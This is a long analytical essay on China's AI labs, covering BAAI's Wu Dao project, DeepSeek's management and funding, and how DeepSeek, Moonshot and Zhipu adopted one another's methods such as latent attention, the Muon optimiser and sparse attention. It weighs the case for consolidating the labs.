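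Other Wu Dao participants went on to build models elsewhere. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, was a co-author of the 2021 paper on GLM. His earlier company, Recurrent AI, worked with Huawei on a rival language model in spring 2021, so his background wasn't only in Wu Dao. The Tsinghua language group behind Wen Yuan later incubated ModelBest, a start-up that makes small, efficient models, according to the group's news page. Lin Junyang, the lead author of M6, was an Alibaba employee and later became technical lead of its Qwen models. In January 2026, Tang, Yang and Lin, by then leaders of three competing teams, spoke at the same Beijing conference. Tang described their models as chasing one another and trading the lead.

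BAAI itself went back to research and shared infrastructure. An unsigned profile by LabIndex says that BAAI deliberately stopped competing to build trillion-parameter models and that its next Wu Dao models, in 2023, had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. It has since done respected work, including Emu3, a single model that handles text, images and video and was the subject of a paper in *Nature*, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. The China Securities Journal reported that BAAI presented four AI agents at its June 2026 conference, including one that helps doctors read heart scans. BAAI is no longer considered a leading developer of general-purpose models.

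### Did pooling fail?

One reading is that the pooled project failed to keep its people and momentum. In 2021 BAAI had something of a lead, with the best-known large models in China, the researchers who understood them and access to a supercomputer. Within two years it had lost that lead to companies, some of them run by its own collaborators.

Part of the reason lies in how the project worked. Tang said that the largest model was too expensive to host for the public, so partner companies took it away on hard disks. BAAI therefore had little chance to learn from users or to earn money for the next model. Some of the code ran only on the supercomputer, so it was useless to anyone with normal chips. Coordinating so many people also caused problems. In April 2022 BAAI had to admit to plagiarism in a 200-page review of large models with nearly a hundred authors. Journalists suspected that senior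 researchers had passed sections to graduate students with as little as a week to write them. Ding and Xiao took the scandal as a sign that BAAI might struggle to manage large collaborations. The scandal is weaker evidence about training models, where a careless contribution would probably show up in the results.

The other reading is that Wu Dao was a training ground. On this view, BAAI let academics run large experiments before investors would pay for them, and the country benefited when they took that experience elsewhere. This fits BAAI's stated aims, which include fostering talent. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has called BAAI the "first stop" for AI talent in Beijing, according to Peking University (2025). But he also described the companies that came out of it as a by-product, so creating competitors doesn't seem to have been the plan.

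Timing helps only a little in choosing between these readings, because so much else changed in the same period. The Carnegie Endowment describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, American controls on advanced chips from October 2022, the shock of ChatGPT that November, and then a looser policy meant to help Chinese companies catch up. GLM-130B finished training in July 2022, so neither the chip controls nor ChatGPT can explain why Tang's group had already shifted its main effort to a model built with Zhipu. They may well explain what happened next, when companies could raise large sums for chatbots by selling shares, which a non-profit could not do.

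The direction of research had also changed. In March 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. This removed the main reason for pursuing record parameter counts. A private lab that had bet on size in 2021 would also have had to change course, and Zhipu did so earlier.

The training-ground reading seems closer to the truth, although Tsinghua deserves at least as much credit as BAAI. Tang's lab, his company and his interest in large models existed before Wu Dao. Much of the work on the first Wen Yuan model must also have been under way before the project's official start, because the model came out only about two months later. Wu Dao probably added experience with larger machines, a shared dataset and a reason for separate groups to talk to one another. It is unknown how much later Zhipu or Moonshot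 would have reached the same point without it.

The case also doesn't show whether a true merger would have kept pace with OpenAI, because BAAI couldn't order anyone to stay and nobody gave it most of China's chips. A merged national lab could have forbidden departures, but then Tang, Yang and the Wen Yuan group could not have built three companies on what they had learned. Beijing's city government, which had paid for much of the institute, didn't treat their departure as a loss. In 2023 it put ModelBest in the first group of companies in its programme for general AI.

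## DeepSeek, a lab built on its own money and its researchers' choices

In 2021, High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, spent 1 billion yuan on a supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Two years later it started the AI lab DeepSeek, which took no money from outside investors until June 2026. DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025, when its R1 model matched a version of OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that his researchers have no quotas and choose many of their own projects, which makes the lab the obvious example for opponents of consolidation. But supporters can point out that it also had far more chips than most Chinese start-ups.

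### From hedge fund to AI lab

Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and founded High-Flyer in 2015 to trade with computer models. By 2021 the fund managed more than 100 billion yuan. It had about 100 graphics chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Its first supercomputer, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan, and Firefly II, with the 10,000 A100s, cost five times as much. Liang told 于 (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do.

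High-Flyer already had chips when ChatGPT set off a rush for them. 于 cites an estimate that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 graphics chips in 2023. High-Flyer announced its plans for large models that April, named the new company DeepSeek in May and lent it some of the fund's staff. Liang talked to venture capital firms, but found they wanted products and a profitable exit as soon as possible. Because High-Flyer funded it, DeepSeek could put off products and concentrate on research.

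### What Liang said about running the lab

Liang described his methods in two long interviews. In the first, in May 2023, he said that High-Flyer hired for ability rather than experience, and that recent graduates filled most of its core technical jobs. He argued that an experienced person will tell you at once how to do something, while a beginner has to work out what suits the present situation. The company had no KPIs, the numerical performance targets many Chinese firms set for staff. He wanted as little management as possible and accepted that innovation would be expensive and sometimes wasteful.

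In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, he said DeepSeek didn't assign roles in advance. He said anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval or ask colleagues from other teams to help, and that management assigned people and chips to ideas that showed promise.

DeepSeek let researchers start their own experiments and decided centrally which ones to expand. Liang also set the limits for these experiments. The lab was betting on mathematics and code, models that handle more than text, and natural language, and it stayed out of consumer products almost entirely.

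This arrangement could plausibly speed up research because most ideas fail and managers can't reliably tell in advance which ones will work. Researchers who can run small tests without permission don't have to persuade anyone to give them chips before they have results. An AI researcher told the interviewer that most labs would reject a plan to redesign attention, a central component of language models, without trying it. DeepSeek tried it and developed multi-head latent attention.

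### How latent attention saves memory

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each new token it uses attention to look back over the earlier ones. For every earlier token it has computed a key, a list of numbers for judging how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the token's information. The current token gets a query. The model compares the query with every key and then averages the values, giving the best matches the most weight:

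output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the first token's value, and w₁ is its weight, which is larger when the token's key matches the query better. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. In standard attention, every head has its own keys and values.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token of a conversation, and the chip has to read it for each new token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that modern chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch data, so they wait for memory.

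Before DeepSeek, the usual remedy was to have several attention heads share one set of keys and values. In a common version, each layer stores eight sets per token, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, or 2,048 numbers in total. Sharing reduces quality somewhat, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

Latent attention keeps separate keys and values for every head but doesn't store them. The model multiplies its internal description of a token, h, by a matrix that shrinks it to a short list of numbers, c, and stores only that. Other matrices can expand c into the keys and values for all the heads:

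c = W_down × h

keys = W_K × c, values = W_V × c

The model learns these matrices during training, so it learns which details it can drop. It also stores one small extra key that records the token's position. Expanding c for every earlier token would be slow. The model can instead multiply a query q by the transpose of W_K once and compare the result directly with c, which gives the same answer as comparing q with the expanded key W_K × c.

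The table gives the storage per token that Zhao and colleagues report for three models. The per-layer figures follow from their totals, at two bytes per number.

| Model | Type of attention | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Layers | Storage per token | Storage for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 576 | 61 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Shared keys and values | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB | 33 GB |
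| Llama-3.1 405B | Shared keys and values | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB | 52 GB |

With 80 gigabytes set aside for the cache, a server could hold 11 conversations of 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3, two with Qwen and one with Llama. Latent attention accounts for only part of this difference. Llama stores 7.3 times as much per token as DeepSeek-V3, but it also has about twice as many layers. Per layer, it stores 3.6 times as much. The saving is larger compared with standard attention with no sharing. The introduction to the 2024 interview puts DeepSeek's memory use at 5 to 13 percent of that level.

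The compression seems to cause little or no loss of quality. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes performance as comparable to that of standard attention. The outside review calls it better, but cites DeepSeek's own earlier paper. It is more convincing that rival Chinese labs later built latent attention into their own models, since they had every reason to check.

Latent attention saves memory mainly when a model is generating text. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design saves compute during both training and generation. V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token in training, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1 405B. Together the two designs made DeepSeek's V2 model so cheap to run that in May 2024 the lab charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. That started the price war that critics of Chinese involution complain about.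 Liang said he hadn't meant to start one and that the lab still made a small profit at that price.

Generating text with less hardware also helps research, because reasoning models learn by producing long answers to many problems. A lab that needs less hardware for each answer can train them on more problems. DeepSeek has kept reducing the memory that generation requires. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its newer models need about 2 percent of the cache of a common shared-key design when the text is a million tokens long.

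### One researcher's idea

The story that latent attention began as a young researcher's personal interest comes from a short exchange in the 2024 interview, in which the interviewer said she had heard it. Liang replied that the researcher had summarised how attention designs were evolving and then thought of designing an alternative. He added that getting it to work took much longer, and that DeepSeek formed a team that spent months on it.

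This is thin evidence for the benefits of autonomy. The interviewer supplied half of the story in her question, and Liang didn't name the researcher. He also had a reason to tell it this way, since he was hiring and believed that hard problems and a good reputation attracted talent. DeepSeek's papers don't establish who did what, because several list their authors alphabetically or by broad department. The story is also about a project that worked, and nobody outside the company knows how many self-chosen projects failed or how many chips they used.

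Liang described the same management style in 2023, a year before the method came out, which supports the story because it shows he didn't invent the style afterwards to explain the success. But individual freedom wasn't the only factor, since management decided to form the team that made the idea work. A junior researcher probably did start the project. It is much harder to say whether a more tightly managed lab would have missed the idea. Researchers at Google, a far larger company, had devised the earlier methods of sharing keys and values.

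Some outsiders credit DeepSeek's engineering more than any one idea. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of DeepSeek's techniques weren't new and the achievement was combining them. Fitting a model's design, number formats and the connections between chips to one another takes close coordination, which a large merged lab might do well.

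Others in China think the lesson lies in how DeepSeek is organised. In an interview summarised in CSET's *Mu-ming Poo*, the prominent scientist Mu-ming Poo argues for academic programmes modelled on DeepSeek's small teams of young researchers, who work largely without supervision. A funding agency could set up small, young teams fairly easily, but Liang's tolerance of waste would be harder to copy because the agency has to account for public money, while he was spending his own company's.

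### Where the researchers trained

Liang said in 2024 that everyone on the V2 team was local and nobody had returned from overseas. Zegart and Johnston (2025) provide a partial check in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. They searched OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people credited in DeepSeek's first five papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025. They found profiles for 211 and a history of employers or universities for 201.

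Of those 201 people, 111 (55 percent) had only had ties to Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24 percent) had studied or worked in the United States, most of them for just a year. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, which covered seven papers and 356 authors, the same two researchers found almost the same share with purely Chinese careers, 145 out of 271 (54 percent).

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek's staff were beginners. The staff's median number of citations was 249, and the median for the 31 people who had worked on all five papers was 501, compared with 338 for the team behind OpenAI's o1. But Zegart and Johnston collected these figures in February 2025, when other researchers were already citing DeepSeek's own papers, so someone who joined straight from university in 2023 could have had hundreds of citations by then.

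OpenAlex's data is a bigger problem. OpenAlex uses an algorithm to match papers to authors, and it often confuses people with the same name, especially Chinese names. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites one OpenAlex author, Xiaohong Chen, with 19,030 publications. Similar mistakes probably affect the Hoover study. Its data shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, although both of his interviews describe an entirely local career. It also lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at American hospitals.

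Mix-ups like these mostly add foreign ties that don't exist, so the true share of people trained only in China may be above 55 percent. They may also distort the finding that authors with American experience are the most cited, because a profile that combines several people will have more citations and more countries. But the sample includes dozens of data annotators and business staff, whose backgrounds reveal little about where China's AI researchers come from. They are less likely to have studied abroad, so including them raises the share trained only in China. "More than half" is therefore a safer conclusion than any exact percentage.

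The Hoover update uses "independence" to mean that China can train its own researchers. It has no data on whether those researchers are free to choose their work. Its findings help the case for consolidation a little, since a national project could find most of its staff at home. They also suggest that other labs could repeat DeepSeek's experience, because it didn't depend on a few rare people who had returned from American labs.

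### Freedom with a large supply of chips

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's main constraint was the bans on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

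By that estimate, four equal Chinese labs could have matched the effective compute of one foreign lab of the same size by pooling all their chips. If they had closed the gap in methods instead, each of the four would have matched that lab separately. DeepSeek was pursuing the second route, which doesn't rule out the first, and because it published its methods, the other labs could benefit too.

DeepSeek was well placed to work on methods because it had chips to spare. The final training run for V3 took about 57 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or 2.788 million chip hours. High-Flyer's older cluster alone had nearly five times as many chips. Semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel guessed in 2024 that the lab had access to more than 50,000 H100-generation chips, though DeepSeek never confirmed this.

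The V3 report lists 148 people under research and engineering. Divided equally among them, the 10,000 A100s alone would have given each person nearly 70, about as many GPUs as some of the smaller Wu Dao models were trained on. At most labs, people would soon have had to queue if anyone could use the cluster without approval.

Letting researchers experiment freely is also expensive. Liang explained in 2023 that copying a known model takes a few training runs, while research requires many comparisons, which take much more compute. The widely quoted cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek's V3 covers only the final run. Zegart and Johnston report that experts put the true cost of the compute closer to half a billion dollars. That figure is also disputed, but whatever the total, most of the cost falls outside the final run.

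DeepSeek therefore supports part of the case for consolidation. Its researchers had freedom because one owner had gathered a large stock of chips in one place and didn't need to rent them out. If ten start-ups had split the same chips, each would have had 1,000, too few for much unplanned work alongside a large training run. A merged national lab could in principle give its researchers more spare compute than High-Flyer did.

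A national project probably wouldn't have chosen this lab, though. If Beijing had pooled the country's best chips in 2021, it would probably have given them to a leading university, one of the internet giants or BAAI. High-Flyer was a hedge fund with no well-known language model, and officials would have had little reason to let it keep 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek exists because someone outside the established institutions could buy chips without explaining why. A merger in 2026 wouldn't shut DeepSeek out, since it is now among the strongest candidates to lead one, but it could prevent the next outsider from getting started.

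### Training on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei suggests how a mandated supplier can delay a lab's work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of R1. The lab tried to train its next model on them and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. According to the newspaper's sources, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned release in May.

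Training a model on new hardware is harder than serving users on it, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and one unstable connection or software fault can stop them all. If a chip fails while answering a user, another can take over. DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026, 15 months after R1. DeepSeek was also redesigning the model, so it is unknown how much of that interval was due to Huawei's chips.

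By mid-2026 Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei hardware, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting analysed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Huawei had allocated more of its Ascend 950 chips to larger internet companies than to DeepSeek. Liang reportedly said those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. The investors don't seem to have been fully convinced, since they asked more questions about training on domestic chips than about anything else.

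In December 2026, TechNode reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, one of DeepSeek's newer models, and that the lab had published the code it uses to run models on them. Running models on Huawei's chips is still a lesser step than training a frontier model on them.

A merged lab would have to adapt its code to Huawei's chips only once, but DeepSeek's published code also spares separate labs some of that work. When its training run failed in 2025, DeepSeek could return to Nvidia's chips. A national project might not have that choice, especially if it was also meant to prove that Chinese chips were good enough. A failed run would then delay the country's main model, not just one company's.

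### New owners and old habits

DeepSeek now has outside funding as well as its own money. In 2024 Liang said he had no plans to raise funds in the short term, but two years later he raised more than 150 billion yuan within five months. The amounts in the table come from 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) and from 智东西, which reports figures first published in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

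| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| State investors | About 2 percent | About 27 percent |
| Votes for investors | None, with the national AI fund outside the arrangement | None |

Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of the first round himself. DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round while it was still under way, partly because top-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive and partly to build reserves in case an AI bubble burst. Liang's remark that the problem was chips, not money, is therefore out of date, because scarce chips now cost so much that a lab needs outside money to buy them.

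The state investors include China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Graylin and colleagues called DeepSeek "partially state-owned" in August, before most of these had invested. The description is accurate but can mislead, because the state's share is small. The investment vehicle for the second round holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so if each investor's stake in the vehicle is proportional to what it paid, state investors hold about 4.7 percent of the company through it. The first round would add a fraction of a percent.

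These shares carry almost no formal power, since the investors have no votes in DeepSeek. The exception is the national AI fund, the only first-round investor whose money didn't go through a partnership that Liang manages. But the fund invested only about 1 billion yuan in each round, and Liang keeps his large majority. Beijing has stronger tools for directing the lab than these shares, including control over travel and investment approvals.

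Whether the new money has changed how people work is harder to establish. According to the leaked minutes from July 2026, Liang told investors that tasks based on the lab's central goals should take up no more than half of anyone's working time. Researchers could spend the other half on whatever interested them, as long as compute was available. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, reports him saying that his staff do no overtime and have no KPIs. (The number 996 stands for working from nine to nine, six days a week.)

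That sounds much like 2023, except that in 2026 the free half of the week depended on spare chips, whereas in 2024 Liang said that anyone could use the cluster at any time without approval. This may just be a more careful description of the same practice, or serving users and training larger models may have used up some of the spare capacity the old system relied on. Half of everyone's time is still an unusually large allowance.

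Other changes suggest that DeepSeek is becoming a more ordinary company. The number of people credited in its main papers has grown by more than half since early 2025, and informal coordination gets harder as a lab grows. In the summer Liang told investors that DeepSeek deliberately neglected many of its products. By October it was updating its tools for AI agents over a national holiday and hiring heavily for a team to manage flexible computing capacity, according to Peng. The planned listing in Shanghai will bring shareholders who expect regular results. But Liang can still resist pressure from investors. When the minutes of the July meeting leaked, he was reportedly so angry that he paused the new funding round and postponed the listing.

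Nearly everything the public knows about working life at DeepSeek, before and after the funding, comes from Liang. DeepSeek's prospectus for the Shanghai listing should help, since companies have to disclose their research spending, staff numbers and risks. Better evidence would come from researchers who have left and can compare DeepSeek with their new employers.

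## Moonshot, Zhipu and their rivals: competition and shared open models

DeepSeek's methods soon spread to its competitors. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek later trained V4 with an optimiser that Moonshot had adapted to large models, and Zhipu has taken methods from both labs. All three compete for the same customers and researchers, yet they publish their weights and long technical reports. They already share many of their findings voluntarily, which is the lightest form of consolidation.

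### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the model's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Both models have 61 layers and use latent attention, DeepSeek's way of storing a compressed record of earlier text. Both are mixture-of-experts models that process each token with eight experts chosen for it and one shared by all tokens.

Moonshot then made changes based on its own tests. K2 selects its eight experts from 384, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. In small-scale experiments, the higher ratio of available to active experts achieved the same accuracy with about 13 percent less compute. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that draw information from earlier text, from 128 to 64. Using 128 heads would have required 83 percent more compute to process a text of 128,000 tokens, while doubling the heads in training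 tests reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent.

Moonshot didn't have to invent latent attention, so it could use its experiments to test settings that DeepSeek had chosen for other purposes. Moonshot then published the results, which DeepSeek could read.

### An optimiser that three labs improved

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's training errors into changes to its parameters. Most labs used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. In 2024, researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once and did well on small models.

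The training errors yield a proposed change to the matrix, M. Like any matrix, M breaks down into directions, each with its own strength:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the strengths. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so the model learns mainly along those. Muon keeps the directions but sets every strength to about 1:

change = U Vᵀ

Directions with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would then count almost equally. Calculating the exact breakdown is slow, so Muon scales M down and applies a short formula five times, which moves each strength x towards 1:

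x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1.

Muon's advantage shrank on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Moonshot, describes two remedies. Some parameters kept growing during training, so the team shrank all parameters slightly at every step, as AdamW does. Muon also makes smaller changes to larger matrices. For a matrix whose longer side is n, the typical change is 1/√n. The largest dimension in K2's experts is 7,168, which gives a change of about 0.012. Multiplying by 0.2√n brings the typical change to 0.2 for every matrix, close to what AdamW produces. A lab can therefore switch from AdamW to Muon and keep its old settings.

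With these remedies, Muon matched AdamW using about 52 percent of the training compute. Moonshot released the code and a trained model along with the paper. Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 about five months later. DeepSeek used it for most of V4, released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* credits the Moonshot paper for both remedies. DeepSeek also changed the formula, adding two gentler rounds at the end that bring the strengths almost exactly to 1.

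By Moonshot's figure, switching to Muon helped a lab's main training run as much as nearly doubling its chips. Merging with a lab of the same size and putting both labs' training chips into one run would bring about the same gain. The figure may be too high, since the team behind the widely used AI programming framework PyTorch cites speed gains of 25 to 35 percent from tests on small models. But even a gain of that size was available to every lab that read the paper, without any of them having to give up its management or its product.

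Muon also caused a problem that the labs solved separately. In one of Moonshot's test runs, the attention scores that compare queries with keys rose above 1,000, which can ruin training. Moonshot changed the optimiser to check each attention head after every step. If a head's highest score exceeds 100, the optimiser shrinks the matrices that produce its queries and keys to bring the score back to 100. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its errors.

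Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) describes another solution, applying Muon to each head's matrices separately, after which the scores stayed stable without a cap on them. DeepSeek's V4 rescales the queries and keys before comparing them, which its new attention design allows but K2's latent attention didn't. K3, Moonshot's successor to K2, also optimises each head separately, an approach Moonshot may have taken from Zhipu or reached independently.

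This episode supports arguments both for and against a merger. Three teams used time and chips on the same problem, and a merged lab could have stopped after the first solution. But Moonshot's own next model didn't rely on that solution alone, and Zhipu found its version while checking something else. Latent attention trained with Muon had scored one to five points below an older design on four tests. DeepSeek had no chance to notice this loss because it trained V3 with AdamW. In the version Zhipu chose, the new method recovered about two-thirds of the loss on average.

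### Sparse attention, from DeepSeek to Zhipu to Moonshot

Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. In September 2025, DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which requires less computation. A small component called an indexer quickly scores each earlier token, and the model applies full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores. If it selects 2,048 tokens from a text of a million, full attention covers about 0.2 percent of them.

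Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for GLM-5 in February 2026, five months after DeepSeek published it. With this method, each token attends to only a selected subset of earlier tokens. According to the paper *GLM-5*, this reduces the compute for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. The saving is much smaller than the number of tokens skipped would suggest, partly because the indexer that selects the subset still has to score every earlier token.

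Zhipu could also copy the procedure for adding sparse attention to a model that had finished most of its training. The indexer first trains on its own for 1,000 steps, and then the whole model adapts to it. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for this, but Zhipu found that 20 billion, about 2 percent as many, were enough. The adapted model did better than the original on two of four long-text tests, tied on one and did slightly worse on the other.

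These labs now use each other's methods. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention keeps a running summary of the text that stays the same size as the text grows. This takes little compute but loses details, so Moonshot combines it with layers that can look up exact tokens. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka found that Zhipu's August 2026 model has 34 layers of Moonshot's attention and 11 that combine DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention. The model also uses DeepSeek's stabilised version of hyper-connections, an earlier method from other researchers that widens the path carrying information from one layer to the next. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, a guide to running the model with open-source software, confirms the mixture of attention types.

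Moonshot then made a similar combination. K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of latent attention. Moonshot released the weights for K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 100 days after those for K3. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and switches the other 24 to DeepSeek's sparse attention.

| Method | First published by | Later used in |
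|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025; GLM-5, February 2026 |
| Muon for large models | Moonshot, February 2025 | GLM-4.5, July 2025; DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026; Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, October 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 |
| Stabilised hyper-connections | DeepSeek, around the start of 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 |

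These methods took five to 14 months to appear in a rival's model. A merger could shorten that delay, because colleagues would hear about a promising result long before publication. Some delay would remain, since a change to a model's basic design usually has to wait for the next big training run.

### What rivals add to sharing

The departments of a merged lab could trade findings too, and probably faster, but they couldn't easily make separate decisions about what to build. The labs have so far handled long texts very differently. DeepSeek-V4 compresses groups of tokens into single entries and, in some layers, searches among those entries. Moonshot put its running summary into three-quarters of K3's layers. Raschka's notes also cover MiMo-V2.6 Pro, a model from the phone maker Xiaomi that uses sliding-window attention, in which some layers see only the most recent tokens.

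Zhipu had tested two of these approaches and found them inadequate. For *GLM-5*, its researchers converted half the layers of an older 9-billion-parameter model to kinds of attention that need less compute, then tested it on finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens. The original model scored about 75.

| Cheaper attention in half of the layers | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Sliding window in every second layer | −30.4 |
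| Sliding window in layers chosen by a search | −5.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a running-summary method | −11.3 |
| Zhipu's simplified version of Gated DeltaNet | −8.3 |

Sparse attention lost only about a third of a point in a separate test on another model. A merged lab with these results in February 2026 could reasonably have put all its long-text research into sparse attention. But Moonshot was already developing Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, which it used in K3 that July and Zhipu had adopted by August. Zhipu's tests were accurate, but they would have been a poor basis for a national decision because they measured what happens when a lab converts an existing model, and a model trained with the new attention from the start may do much better.

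The labs also improved the connections between layers in different ways. DeepSeek widened the path between layers with its version of hyper-connections, while Moonshot's attention residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier ones. Raschka reports that attention residuals bring a small but consistent improvement and add about 4 percent to the cost of training. Nobody has published a full-scale comparison of the two, and the next generation of models may use either.

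K3 shows what one of these independent bets can achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that changes to the design, data and training methods together made the model's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. It ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models it tested. Outside tests broadly support this ranking. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second only to Fable 5 in an independent test of AI agents doing office work.

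Rivalry also puts pressure on whoever is ahead. Zhipu had the top open-weight model on several public rankings in February 2026, DeepSeek claimed the best results for an open model in April, and Moonshot took the lead in July. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Moonshot's K3 scored 67.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 46.2. At the end of August, Zhipu reported 63.4 for GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about a ninth of K3's parameters.

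These scores are rough, because the companies run many of the tests themselves under different conditions. On a test of office automation, GLM-5.2 scored 12.9 in Moonshot's table and 26.2 in Zhipu's. Six weeks is too short to design and train a model, so GLM-5.3-Flash can't have been a response to K3. In the short run, competition probably affects release dates more than research. Earlier releases still speed up sharing, because rivals can't study a model until it is released.

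When a lab across Beijing does better under the same export controls, Moonshot's managers can't easily blame the shortage of chips. A merged Chinese lab would still be behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and a supporter of merging could argue that this is enough pressure. But the merged lab's managers could blame the gap on the chip shortage, perhaps rightly.

### Price cuts, poaching and repeated training

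Lin finds involution in prices, hiring and the ambitions of provincial governments. Some of it wastes resources that research needs, and some only makes the industry less profitable.

A price cut moves money from a lab to its customers without using up any chips. It slows research if the lab would have spent that money on compute and can't replace it. The price war of 2024 did the most damage to mid-sized firms. In May 2026, DeepSeek made a 75 percent price cut on V4-Pro permanent, and Lin expected competitors to retaliate. But the leading labs could raise money from investors in 2026, and they had little profit to lose in China. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little there and that growth comes from customers abroad.

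Cheap models also slow research because they attract more use, which takes up chips. But a lab that charges low prices has to find ways to use less compute, and these often help research too. Zhipu reports that its new model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, costs 4.5 cents per task at a discounted price, for results that had recently cost about ten times as much.

Competition also does not always push prices down. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts this with DeepSeek's R1, which sold as a cheap substitute. A Chinese lab with a good enough model could evidently charge a high price two months after DeepSeek's price cut.

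K3's popularity revealed a more serious drawback of keeping the labs separate. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, published in the newsletter genaiassembling, says Moonshot ran short of compute and had to stop taking new subscribers for a time. Other Chinese companies were using their chips to run weaker models. A merged developer could have moved chips to the best model within days. Publishing the weights partly solved the problem, because any company with enough chips could then offer K3. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips to run it. Moonshot would earn less from those companies' users, but the chips would run a better model.

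Poaching is harder to judge. Lin accepts that a competitive job market has benefits but objects to firms that hire away rivals' researchers when they could train new ones. The main loss comes when a key person leaves in the middle of a project. The money spent on bidding matters less, since the researcher keeps working in the field. But that person also brings the new employer knowledge that no technical report contains, including what the old team tried without success. Chinese labs are well placed for this exchange. Moonshot and Zhipu are both in Beijing, where talent, money and technical resources are increasingly concentrated, according to DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026).

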